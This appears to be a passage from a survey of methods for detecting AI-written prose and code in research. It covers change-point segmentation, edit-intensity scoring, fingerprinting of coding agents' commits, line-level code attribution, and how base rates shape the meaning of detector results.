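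The theorem requires each segment to have a single author and even the shortest segment to contain enough evidence, so it may not apply to a single AI sentence in a human paragraph. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where neighbouring scores are related and the variances are only roughly known, but it still assumes that all human sentences have the same average score. A methods section may score differently from an introduction even when one person wrote both, so the algorithm could mistake the move between them for a change of author.

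### Results when the boundaries are clean

To test the method, Li and colleagues took 100 human documents each from WikiQA, a collection of news articles and a collection of stories. They had GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 replace part of each text, with a single boundary at a random position. They scored sentences with AdaDetectGPT, a trained variant of Fast-DetectGPT, and measured errors with WindowDiff. This metric slides a window along the text, counts the true and predicted boundaries inside it, and averages the difference between the two counts, so a perfect score is zero.

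| Method | WikiQA | News | Story |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted change points | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted change points | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Majority vote among nearby sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Each sentence alone | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| TextTiling, which cuts where the topic changes | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The change-point methods score best or joint best on all three collections. However, TextTiling (last row) made no cuts in this test and still got a WindowDiff of about 0.3. Compared with that baseline, 0.10 on news is a clear improvement, 0.19 on WikiQA is a moderate one, and 0.28 on stories is barely an improvement. In a further test on stories by GPT-5-mini, the lowest WindowDiff came from setting the threshold so high that the method almost never made a cut.

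Weighting also made little difference here. It helped more in a test where the units were paragraphs of very different lengths, as the theory predicts.

#### LA-CPD

Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LA-CPD*, published a more elaborate method in September 2026, about four months later. They trained a small language model on 4,000 pairs of human and AI sentences to produce scores like those of Fast-DetectGPT. Their program then chooses cuts using two kinds of evidence:

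1. **Fit within segments.** The program measures how far the scores in each segment lie from the segment's average, giving long sentences more weight. A good set of cuts leaves little misfit.
2. **Change across the cut.** It compares up to six sentences on each side of a cut. The formula is the square of the weighted CUSUM, applied to this small window. One odd sentence has less influence than it would in a comparison of two neighbours.

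The program finds the best positions for zero, one, two and three cuts, and then decides how many to keep. More cuts always allow a closer fit, so it charges for each one by choosing the number of cuts *k* that minimises

*n* log(*R*/*n*) + 10(*k* + 1),

where *n* is the number of sentences and *R* is the remaining misfit. In a document of 40 sentences, an extra cut has to reduce the misfit by at least 22% to be worth making. In one of 200 sentences, a reduction of 5% is enough.

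The main test used 1,000 documents built from human stories and news articles, with AI passages written by GPT-5.5. LA-CPD labelled 79.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 74.7% for a weighted change-point method that chose the number of cuts in a similar way. The results varied with how the text was arranged. In the table, AI-F1 measures how well the program found whole AI passages. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted passages that are correct) and the share of true passages found, and a perfect score is 1. A predicted passage counts as correct if its overlap with a true passage is more than half of the text the two cover together.

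| Document | Sentence accuracy | AI-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human throughout | 0.907 | – |
| Human, then AI from a new sentence | 0.791 | 0.768 |
| Human, then AI from mid-sentence | 0.817 | 0.813 |
| Human, AI, human | 0.714 | 0.338 |
| Human, AI, human, AI | 0.750 | 0.562 |

In the 200 fully human stories and news articles, LA-CPD wrongly labelled an average of 9.3% of sentences as AI-written, while labelling each sentence alone got 59.6% wrong. LA-CPD's segments contain at least six sentences, so its false labels cover whole passages rather than scattered sentences. An average of 9.3% means that at least 19 of the 200 documents must have contained a wrongly labelled passage.

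The test included no fully AI-written documents, although Yang and colleagues had considered including them. This is a serious gap, because LA-CPD labels any document without a boundary as human. If an agent wrote a whole paper in a uniform style and LA-CPD correctly found no boundaries, the program would attribute every sentence to a person. It also labels any document of fewer than 12 sentences as human, because the document is too short to divide. An investigator would need to run a separate detector on the whole document before using the map.

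The program is also weakest on an AI passage between two human ones, a pattern that seems likely when a researcher asks an agent to fill a gap in a draft. It makes at most three cuts, which was enough for the test documents because none had more than three boundaries, but would be too few for a 200-sentence paper in which the researcher and the agent had alternated a dozen times.

LA-CPD's results on other collections were uneven. It labelled 92.2% of sentences correctly in news articles continued by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 55.2% in question-answering passages continued by the same model, where its AI-F1 was 0.040. When Yang and colleagues gave the program the true number of boundaries, which an investigator does not usually know, accuracy on the question-answering passages rose to 89.4% and AI-F1 to 0.918. The sentence scores had contained most of the necessary information, but the program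 had chosen the wrong number of boundaries.

A detector can label most tokens correctly and still miss most AI-written passages. *DAMASHA* (Teja, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mixed texts that included deliberate misspellings and other alterations meant to fool detectors. Its best model labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly but matched only 45.75% of the AI passages, even though an overlap of 30% counted as a match. A few wrong labels can split a passage into pieces without much effect on the share of correct tokens. The passage score is more relevant to someone deciding which paragraphs to ask an author about.

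### When AI edits text instead of writing it

Marking the boundaries between human and AI text makes sense if the researcher wrote one paragraph and the agent wrote the next, but much less if the researcher wrote both and asked the agent to polish them. The agent may have changed every sentence a little, and then there is no correct place to put a boundary.

#### Labelling individual words

In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to attribute each word to a human or an AI. They started with 11,200 human-written news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, and had language models paraphrase selected passages, usually in several rounds. The revised passages made up 36% of the average text. The researchers labeled each word in a revised passage as AI-written unless the same word, in the same tense, had appeared in the original passage, in which case it kept its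 earlier label.

This rule is easy to apply, but it can give odd results. Suppose a researcher writes "We removed duplicate records before the analysis" and a model changes it to "Before the analysis, duplicate records were removed". Only "were" is new, so the rule would attribute nearly the whole sentence to the researcher, even though the model rearranged all of it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is one of several reasonable definitions of authorship.

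Fast-DetectGPT identified AI-written text barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.507 on single words and 0.510 on sentences. DeBERTa, a language model that Su and colleagues trained on labelled examples from the same collection, did far better, with an F1 of 0.831 on words and 0.966 on sentences. But it transferred poorly between this collection and another with a different way of revising text, so its high scores may partly reflect patterns specific to this set of paraphrases.

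Estimating the amount of AI text was easier than finding it. The trained model's estimate of the AI share of a document was off by an average of 1.84 percentage points. Even Fast-DetectGPT, which could not tell which words were AI-written, was off by only 12.65 points. Human words labeled as AI can offset AI words labeled as human, so an accurate percentage does not show that the right words were highlighted.

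#### EditLens and the degree of editing

EditLens, which Thai, Emi and colleagues presented in 2026, scores a whole text for how much AI has edited it, without looking for boundaries. Its training data pair human texts with AI-edited and fully AI-generated versions. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes one set-up in which a score below 0.16 means human, a score from 0.16 to 0.63 means AI-edited, and anything higher means AI-generated.

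That paper's main finding, stated in its title, counts against using stylometry to detect AI editing. Some traces do remain in word choice. AI-edited text contained "notably" 27 times as often as human writing, "consequently" 21 times as often and "additionally" six times as often. EditLens can use such clues because it takes the text itself as input, but none of the study's 14 stylistic features captured them. The clues are also easy to remove, and many people write "notably" without using AI.

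A single score also doesn't show which parts of a paper an AI system edited. If EditLens gives a paper a score of 0.4, an AI system probably edited it, but the edits could be in the abstract, the results or only the acknowledgements.

#### Scope and intensity in MixDetect

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, separate two things that one score mixes together: how much of the text the AI edited, and how heavily. For each word, their program predicts the probability *q* that AI editing affected it, and the intensity *μ* of the edit if there was one. It then calculates three figures for the whole text:

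- **Scope**, *Q*, is the average of *q* over all the words.
- **Intensity**, *M*, is the average of *μ*, counting each word in proportion to its *q*.
- **Overall magnitude**, *S*, is *Q* × *M*.

Light editing of 60% of the words, at an intensity of 0.2, gives an overall magnitude of 0.12. Heavy rewriting of 15% of the words, at an intensity of 0.8, gives the same magnitude. The two cases may call for different questions, because the light edit may be a grammar check, while the heavy rewriting of one part could have changed a conclusion.

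The training labels came from comparing each edited text with its original. An unchanged word counts as unedited, and a new word with no counterpart in the original has an intensity of 1. A replacement gets a value between 0 and 1, which is higher the more its meaning differs from that of the original word. Deleted words have no label because they don't appear in the edited text. The labels therefore don't capture deletions that change a research paper's claims, such as removing "in a small sample".

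After training, the program needs only the finished text. Bao and colleagues report that it scored a macro-F1 of 0.916 when sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 0.881 for EditLens and 0.414 for Fast-DetectGPT. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. On emails, which were not in the program's training data, its score fell to 0.865 and EditLens's fell to 0.674.

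The 0.916 is for labelling whole texts, and the program is less accurate about individual words. It picked out edited words with an AUC of 0.885. A version that predicted one combined score for each word reached 0.945, so separating scope from intensity made the program worse at this task. Its estimates of intensity are less trustworthy than its estimates of scope, since the intensity estimates for replaced words had a correlation of only 0.384 with the reference values.

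In one test, Bao and colleagues checked whether the program reacts to any revision, even a human one. They compared first drafts from 86 writers or groups of related texts with human and AI revisions of the same drafts. The average magnitude was 0.011 for both the first drafts and the human revisions, and 0.594 for the AI revisions. In all 86 cases, the AI revision scored higher than either human version.

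#### Performance on unfamiliar text

Independent tests of these tools are less encouraging. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 16 sets of human and machine text that varied by subject, language, model and writing task. Some texts included deliberate attempts to fool detectors. The AUC of Fast-DetectGPT ranged from 0.43 to 0.89 and that of EditLens from 0.31 to 0.75, so each tool did worse than chance (0.5) on at least one set.

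Quaremba and colleagues propose detecting machine text from a language model's internal activity instead of the probabilities it gives to words. They look for a direction in that activity that separates human from machine text, and measure how far a new text lies along it. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar kinds of text by up to 0.11. The measure also rose with the extent of AI editing, so it could be used to score edited prose, though like EditLens it would score the text as a whole.

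### How the test texts differ from real drafting

To test a detector, researchers need to know whether a person or a model wrote each sentence, and the easiest way is to build the text themselves. They have built benchmarks in different ways. Li and colleagues had a model continue a human text in the same style. Yang and colleagues had a model either continue a text or fill a gap in it, and aimed for AI passages of at least 40 tokens. Su and colleagues had models paraphrase finished human passages. Bao and colleagues mainly used pairs in which a model had edited a complete human text on request.

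Unlike all of these procedures, real drafting often leaves no clear record of who wrote what. A researcher may give an agent some notes, keep half of a paragraph it writes, move two sentences elsewhere, and later ask it to polish the whole section. By then, one sentence may contain the researcher's idea, the agent's wording and the researcher's correction. In the filter case, where the researcher and the agent edited each other's work, much of the paper might be mixed in this way.

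CoAuthor is the closest to real drafting of the datasets in these tests. It contains 1,445 writing sessions by 63 people, who wrote stories and argumentative essays in an editor that offered suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. The editor logged every suggestion, whether the writer accepted it, and what the writer changed afterwards, so each sentence could be labelled as human, AI-written or collaborative. Li and colleagues adapted their method to sort segments into three groups, treating the middle group as collaborative. The WindowDiff error was 0.36, compared with 0.70 for labelling sentences separately, but the method found on average 2.7 fewer boundaries per document than there were. GPT-3 is also far less capable than current models, and neither stories nor school-style essays are much like research papers.

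Most of the benchmarks also start with human text and add AI text to it, but AI-led research can go the other way. In the ALIFE paper by Lange and colleagues, for example, agents wrote the draft and people revised it. Bao and colleagues tested this direction on two collections of AI text that people had edited, where the estimated AI magnitude should fall. It fell for 96.8% of the texts edited by professional writers, but for only 66.5% of the AI responses corrected by expert editors.

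## Identifying AI-written code when it is unlabelled

Some agents sign their code by committing from their own account or by adding a commit trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that names the tool as a co-author. Users can turn these signatures off, and an investigator who finds none has to work from the code and the commit message. Telling known agents apart this way is fairly easy, telling an agent's commit from a person's is harder, and finding the AI-written lines inside a file is hardest.

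### How code stylometry began

Code stylometry began as a way of identifying human programmers. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) trained a classifier to match C++ programs from the Google Code Jam contest to the contestants who wrote them. The classifier used layout, such as tabs and blank lines, vocabulary, such as names and keywords, and syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. The instruction "if *x* is negative, return 0" becomes an "if" node with a comparison and a return statement beneath it, and the tree is the same whether the programmer types the instruction on one line or four. Counting which kinds of node sit directly beneath which others reveals habits such as deep nesting. After training on about eight short files per person, the classifier reached 94% accuracy among 1,600 programmers.

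Formatting tools remove part of this evidence. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), a method that relied on layout identified 27.5% of programmers, but only 4.5% after a standard tool had reformatted the code. Reformatting does not change syntax trees, but a project's conventions can still lead everyone to use the same names and structures. Later edits also mix several people's habits in one file. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the project) underwent further changes. *RoPGen* (2022) describes the attribution of files with several authors as "little understood".

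Short pieces of code are also harder to attribute than whole files. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) matched single fragments to one of 106 programmers with about 73% accuracy, and reached 99% by combining many fragments from the same account. This works if each account belongs to one person, but a researcher and an AI agent may commit from the same account, and combining its fragments would then mix their code.

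*Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) reviews 47 studies and finds that most of the research involves choosing an author from a fixed list of candidates and relies on a few datasets. A fixed list suits determining which of five known agents wrote some code, but not whether any AI system wrote it.

### Telling known agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier that combines many small decision trees identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, using 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request's description, the shape of the change, the code and the time of submission.

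This figure appears to be an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex made 65% of them. The scores for individual agents ranged from 0.99 for Codex and Copilot to 0.67 for Claude Code, and their simple average is 0.89. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 to Devin.

The most important feature was the share of commits with multi-line messages. Ghaleb first took this to mean that Codex wrote unusually detailed messages, but reversed that reading in an August 2026 follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026). Ghaleb explains that Codex stood out because its messages were short, and that an importance score shows how well a feature separates the agents but not in which direction. Trailers had also distorted the feature, since a one-line message with a trailer counts as several lines. Removing the trailers and other markers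 cut the share of multi-line commits from 0.84 to 0.28 for Devin and from 0.55 to 0.02 for Copilot, so part of what had looked like writing style was probably the agents' signatures.

AgenTag removes explicit markers in three steps. It deletes the trailers, then the links and templates that identify a tool, and finally any remaining mention of an agent's name. The table shows F1 scores for a model that used only the text of pull requests and commit messages.

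| Agent | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 |
| Weighted average | 0.973 | 0.947 |

Most of the agents are still recognisable without their signatures. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests open with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code is the exception. Its lower score without signatures is more reliable than its score with them, because the dataset identified Claude Code's pull requests by their trailers. A model that can read the trailers is partly using the same information that determined the label.

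The code itself added almost nothing. In a test with more equal numbers of pull requests from each agent, the text alone gave an F1 of 0.890. Adding the behavioural features raised it to 0.909, and adding the code changes as well gave 0.907. The code changes alone gave 0.589, and other ways of representing the code did no better. For human programmers, by contrast, code style is the main clue. Ghaleb suggests that agents are optimised to produce conventional code and differ more in how they describe it. However, the model processed only the first 4,000 characters of added code in each pull request, so it may have missed some differences.

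If one of a laboratory's agents keeps making the same mistake, the laboratory could use a fingerprint like this to search for unsigned pull requests that resemble that agent's work. But a classifier that can only choose among five agents will attribute code to one of them even when a person wrote it.

### Telling agent commits from human ones

AgenTag can also separate agents' pull requests from human ones, with an F1 of 0.89 on balanced sets. It scored 0.81 when it used only the pull request's text and was tested on repositories (projects with their stored history) absent from training. However, agents write half of the pull requests in a balanced set, far more than in most projects.

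Horikawa and colleagues ran a much larger test in October 2026, keeping agent commits in the proportion they found them. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public GitHub repositories over three periods: before language-model assistants (2020–21), after assistants but before agents (2023–24), and after agents became available (June 2025 to August 2026). They identified Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by their accounts, and Claude Code by its commit trailer. They labelled a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI and did not come from a known bot.

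They then masked the signatures by deleting every line that credited an agent, announced generated code, linked to a tool or matched a company's template, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained the detectors on some repositories and tested them on commits from others.

One detector used 32 measurements, such as the length of the message and the number of changes per file. Others used the words themselves, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The main test covered 2,704,768 commits from the third period, 5.9% of them made by agents. Recall in the table is the share of agent commits that a detector caught.

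| What the detector used | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 measurements | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| Words in the message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Words in the code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

The most precise detector had an AUC of 0.859 but a precision of only 0.332, so about two in three of the commits it flagged were labelled as human-written. In a typical batch of 10,000 commits, agents would have written 590. The detector would flag about 880 commits, roughly 290 by agents and 590 by people, and would miss the other 300 agent commits. Its false positive rate is only about 6%, but people write so many more of the commits that false alarms outnumber correct flags.

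This problem is hard to see in some summary scores. The same detector had a weighted F1 of 0.919, but labelling every commit as human would have given about 0.912.

Using a recent language model as the judge did not solve the problem either. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, given 16 labelled examples in its prompt, had an AUC of 0.802. The detector with 32 measurements had an AUC of 0.783 on the same sample, and the difference could be due to chance.

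The true precision might be higher than these figures, because agents that left no signature may have written some of the commits labelled human. AgenTag's results make this plausible. Its classifier had no access to explicit signs of AI use, yet 39% of the "human" pull requests it scored above 0.9 contained one, compared with 5% of all "human" pull requests. But Horikawa and colleagues say that the direction of the bias from wrong labels is unknown. They also tested only commits whose signatures they had masked themselves, and people who deliberately hide their use of AI may change more than the signature.

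#### Why message length and change size matter most

Agents write much longer commit messages than people. In a typical repository, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. The changes were larger too, with a median of 60 changed lines for Claude Code and 21 for people across the whole dataset. Presumably, the messages are longer because a long summary takes the user no effort, and the changes are larger because an agent can finish more of a task before it commits.

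Several of the study's results suggest that the detectors were mostly measuring these two things:

- Without the message features, the AUC of the detector with 32 measurements fell from 0.792 to 0.645. Removing any other group of features barely changed it.
- A detector with only three numbers (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as with all 32 measurements.
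- Adding measurements of code style and vocabulary raised the AUC by just 0.013.

In the most direct test, Horikawa and colleagues paired each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, programming language and month, with a similar message length and similar numbers of changed lines and files. For Claude Code, the AUC of the detector with 32 measurements fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely above chance. The AUC of the detector that used words fell from 0.860 to 0.600. With only the code change as input, it scored 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot. How agents write code therefore seems to contribute little to the overall AUC of 0.716 from code changes alone.

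Copilot was easier to recognise than Claude Code in the matched pairs, with an AUC of 0.737 from the words. Leaving in the co-author trailers and "Initial plan" lines would have raised this to 0.907. Studies that remove such signatures less carefully could easily report much better detection than an investigator would get on unsigned code.

Length is weak evidence about any one person. A researcher who writes careful messages will look more like an agent, and an agent told to be brief will be harder to detect. Human commits are also getting longer. When the researchers trained a detector against human commits from 2023–24 instead of recent ones, its AUC was 0.841 rather than 0.792, so comparing against older human work makes detection look easier than it is.

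#### New agents and later months

Horikawa and colleagues simulated the arrival of a new tool by leaving one agent, and every repository in which it appeared, out of training. They then tested whether the detectors could distinguish that agent from people.

| Agent left out of training | Its commits in the test | AUC from measurements | AUC from words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.702 | 0.524 |
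| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Devin | 75 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Google Jules | 313 | 0.921 | 0.835 |

The words that gave the best results for agents in the training data were almost useless for Claude Code when it was left out of that data. Message length and change size transferred better. The high scores for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules are based on few commits. They may also partly reflect these agents' similarity to Claude Code, which also writes long messages and dominated the training data in those tests.

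An investigator also has to choose a cutoff, and a cutoff based on known agents worked badly for new ones. With the 32-measurement approach, such a cutoff flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, about 700 of 141,034. For Google Jules, which had the highest AUC in the table, only about one in 48 flagged commits came from the agent.

Even for a familiar agent, performance changed from month to month. A detector trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025. The AUC fell to 0.61 in May 2026 and recovered to 0.78 in August, although the detector had not changed. One possible explanation is that the detector was responding to how projects merged Copilot's commits, which had little to do with who wrote the code. Some projects combine all of a pull request's commits into one, which produces a long message with a recognisable template. In February 2026, 26.3%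 of Copilot's messages had an "Initial plan" line. By April only 8.8% did, though the figure later recovered.

Retraining helped in some cases. For Claude Code in August 2026, training the word-based detector on data up to July 2026, instead of on June 2025 alone, raised its AUC from 0.631 to 0.801. For Copilot, more training data gave no clear improvement.

### Finding AI-written lines inside a file

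A commit score covers the whole change, but a faulty filter may take up only three lines of it. To test whether detectors can work at that scale, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, mixed AI-written lines into human files whose original text they knew. They started with 4,814 Python files from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code from 2019, before AI coding assistants were common. Three models wrote the AI lines: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-OSS-120b. For each file and model, the procedure was as follows:

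1. The model chose self-contained pieces of code to replace. The target share varied from 10% to 100% of the file.
2. It deleted those pieces and put a comment in place of each one, describing what the missing code should do.
3. It wrote new code from the comments.
4. A program compared the result with the original. It labelled surviving lines as human and new lines as AI-written.

The comments stand in for a developer's requests to an assistant. The researchers also left a random 10% of the files unchanged, so that a detector could not rely on every file containing AI code. The final dataset has 10,488 versions of 4,196 files, and AI wrote 17% of the 2.8 million lines.

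Patterson and colleagues tested two detectors. The better one, AIGCode Detector, makes small changes to code and measures how much less predictable the code becomes for a language model. Its best F1 scores were 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for chunks, which are runs of consecutive lines with the same author. Both were for code by GPT-OSS-120b, on lines the researchers classed as trivial, such as comments, blank lines and lone brackets. On GPT-OSS-120b's more substantial lines, which an investigator would care about more, the scores were 0.53 and 0.44.

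Even these scores may overstate the detector's accuracy. The F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and its recall, but the chunk score of 0.48 is below both (0.54 and 0.56). It is therefore probably an average over the human and AI classes, and guessing would achieve an average recall of 0.50. The chunk test also gave the detector the true boundaries between human and AI code, which an investigator wouldn't have. The other detector, DroidDetect, labelled nearly everything as AI-written. On GPT-OSS-120b's substantial lines, it caught 99% of the AI code, but only 27% of the lines it flagged were AI-written.

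None of the three models is among the strongest now available, so these results say little about how current agents' code would score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained a newer detector on code by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and two other models. They made two versions of a small language model, one adapted to AI-written files and the other to human-written files. The score for each token is

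score = log *p*(AI) − log *p*(human),

where the two probabilities come from the two versions. If the AI version gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the human version gives it 0.1, the base-2 score is 2. If both give it 0.9, the score is zero, because the token was predictable whoever wrote it. A further program combines the scores into a judgement about each line, using the surrounding code as context.

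On HybridCodeAuthorship, this method had an F1 of 62.5% for single lines. Xu and colleagues present this as an improvement on 56%, but they calculated F1 for the AI lines only, so the figures may not be comparable. Their AUC was 0.786 for whole files but 0.589 for lines, which they describe as near chance. A typical AI passage in this dataset is only two lines long, which leaves very little evidence. A model that fills a gap in human code also tends to copy the surrounding names and layout.

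This detector relies little on formatting and more on comments. In the main test, on the researchers' own files, removing all formatting differences lowered the AUC by only 3.5 percentage points. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of human files, the basic version caught 47.1% of files with AI code, but only 21.4% when it ignored comments, so someone could try to avoid detection by deleting them.

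False alarms are a bigger problem when classifying individual lines than whole files. Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022 and treated all of the code as human-written. The detector wrongly flagged under 1% of the files but 17.33% of the lines. At that rate, it would mark about 690 lines of a 4,000-line human-written program as AI-written.

AI-written research code may be especially hard to identify. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on solutions to programming problems and also tested them on other kinds of code. The average macro-F1 was 0.63 on the same kind of code in the same languages, but 0.20 on research code and general software in those languages. Over the whole test, every trained detector did worse than random guessing. In a separate test with four categories of code, the best detector labelled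 58% of files of mixed human and AI code as entirely AI-written, so it would tend to miss the human contribution to a mixed project.

### What a reviewer can use the scores for

A reviewer with limited time can use commit scores to decide what to read or ask about first. Among the 1% of commits that the 32-measurement detector scored highest, agents had written 31.6%, compared with 5.9% of all commits. Reading these top-scoring commits would find about five times as many agent commits as reading a random sample of the same size. But it would find only 5.3% of all agent commits, and most of the commits read would be human-written. Sorting by message length and change size would probably work almost as well and be much easier to explain to the person asked about a commit.

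A high score doesn't justify labelling a commit as AI-written, and a low score is even weaker evidence that a person wrote it, especially if the agent is new. Scores are also a poor way to track AI use over time. The drop in Copilot's AUC, for example, could make it look as if people had stopped using Copilot when only the form of its commits had changed.

In the filter case, a reviewer might use the scores to choose which commit to ask the researcher about, and the researcher could then look for the conversation that led to it. Line-level highlighting would add little, because the detectors perform close to chance on passages of a few lines. None of these scores measure whether code is correct, so a reviewer looking for the faulty filter would do better to check every step that drops records. A reviewer who reads only the high-scoring commits will miss the researcher's own mistakes.

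Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that an AI detector's score could not have settled. A pull request to an open-source media player changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and carried no agent signature. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. A detector would probably have given such a large change a high score, but the maintainer already knew it was large. A maintainer can refuse a change that is too big to review without proving who wrote it.

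## Deciding whether a detector's result counts as evidence

To decide what to do about a paper that a detector has flagged, an editor or research-integrity officer needs to know the chance that an AI system wrote it. The detector's false positive rate alone does not give that chance.

### How the base rate changes the answer

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The chance the editor wants is the detector's precision. The earlier formula for precision is a case of Bayes' rule: it divides the share of papers that are AI-written and flagged by the share flagged for any reason. At a base rate of *b*, it gives

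precision = 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 papers.

| Base rate | AI-written papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 82.6% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |

Odds are often easier to work with. A flag is 90 times as likely for an AI-written paper as for a human one, so it multiplies the odds that a paper is AI-written by 90. With a base rate of 1%, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 90 to 99, slightly worse than even. The factor of 90 measures the strength of the evidence and is the same whatever the base rate.

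The base rate should come from papers like the one in question, and it has risen fast in some fields. *SnapJudge (2026)* ran a detector for mathematical writing, with a false positive rate of 0.01%, on passages from papers on the preprint server arXiv. The share of passages flagged rose from at most 0.1% in any field in 2022 to between 12.5% and 42.5% in 2026, depending on the field and on whether the passage was ordinary prose or a proof. At a base rate of 20%, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 96%. Low base rates are therefore a weaker objection to detectors than they used to be, at least in fields where AI writing is common.

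### What independent audits found

The best commercial detectors now have false positive rates far below the 1% in the example. Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. According to a research brief on the audit, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Pangram's error rates were close to zero, while the open-source detector mislabelled up to 78% of human text.

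Later tests gave similar results. The research group Epoch AI ran the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people wrote before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. *Synthetic Sources? (2026)* found no false flags from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. In the largest test, reported in Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* had published between 2009 and 2018.

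The size of these tests matters. A detector that makes no errors on 200 texts could still have a false positive rate of about 1.5%. One error in 5,000 is much stronger evidence, because the 95% confidence interval ends at 0.11%. If 1% of papers are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them, 89% of the papers it flags would be AI-written even at that upper limit, and 98% would be at the measured rate of 0.02%. An editor should take a clear positive result from such a detector seriously as a sign that AI worked on the text.

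These low error rates depend on the length of the passage and on which labels count as a positive result. In its account of the 2025 audit, the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business notes that all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized (2026)* tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found that they rarely labeled a human essay "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

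A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite *PNAS* abstracts and gave Pangram 400 rewrites by each model. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. If 20% of papers were Muse-Glimmer rewrites, a "human" label would lower the probability that a paper was one of them from 20% to only about 17%. Rewriting text to avoid detection also lowers detection rates. Such results also go out of date, and Pangram retired the tested version on September 30, 2026.

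### Testing one paper many times

An editor who checks every sentence of a paper is running hundreds of tests. Suppose a person wrote all 200 sentences, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human sentences. The expected number of false flags is 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Two flagged sentences in a paper of this length are therefore no reason to suspect the author. Some detectors have had a higher error rate for sentences. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin, which makes a popular detector, put its own rate at 4%, which would mean eight false flags in 200 sentences.

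In practice the errors are correlated, because one author's sentences have a similar style. This concentrates the same expected number of false flags in fewer papers. If errors always came in blocks of ten sentences, the chance of at least one false flag in a human paper would fall from 87% to 18%. In the extreme case, the detector would flag all 200 sentences in 1% of human papers and none in the rest. A long run of flagged sentences is less conclusive than it looks, since one feature of the author's style could explain all of them.

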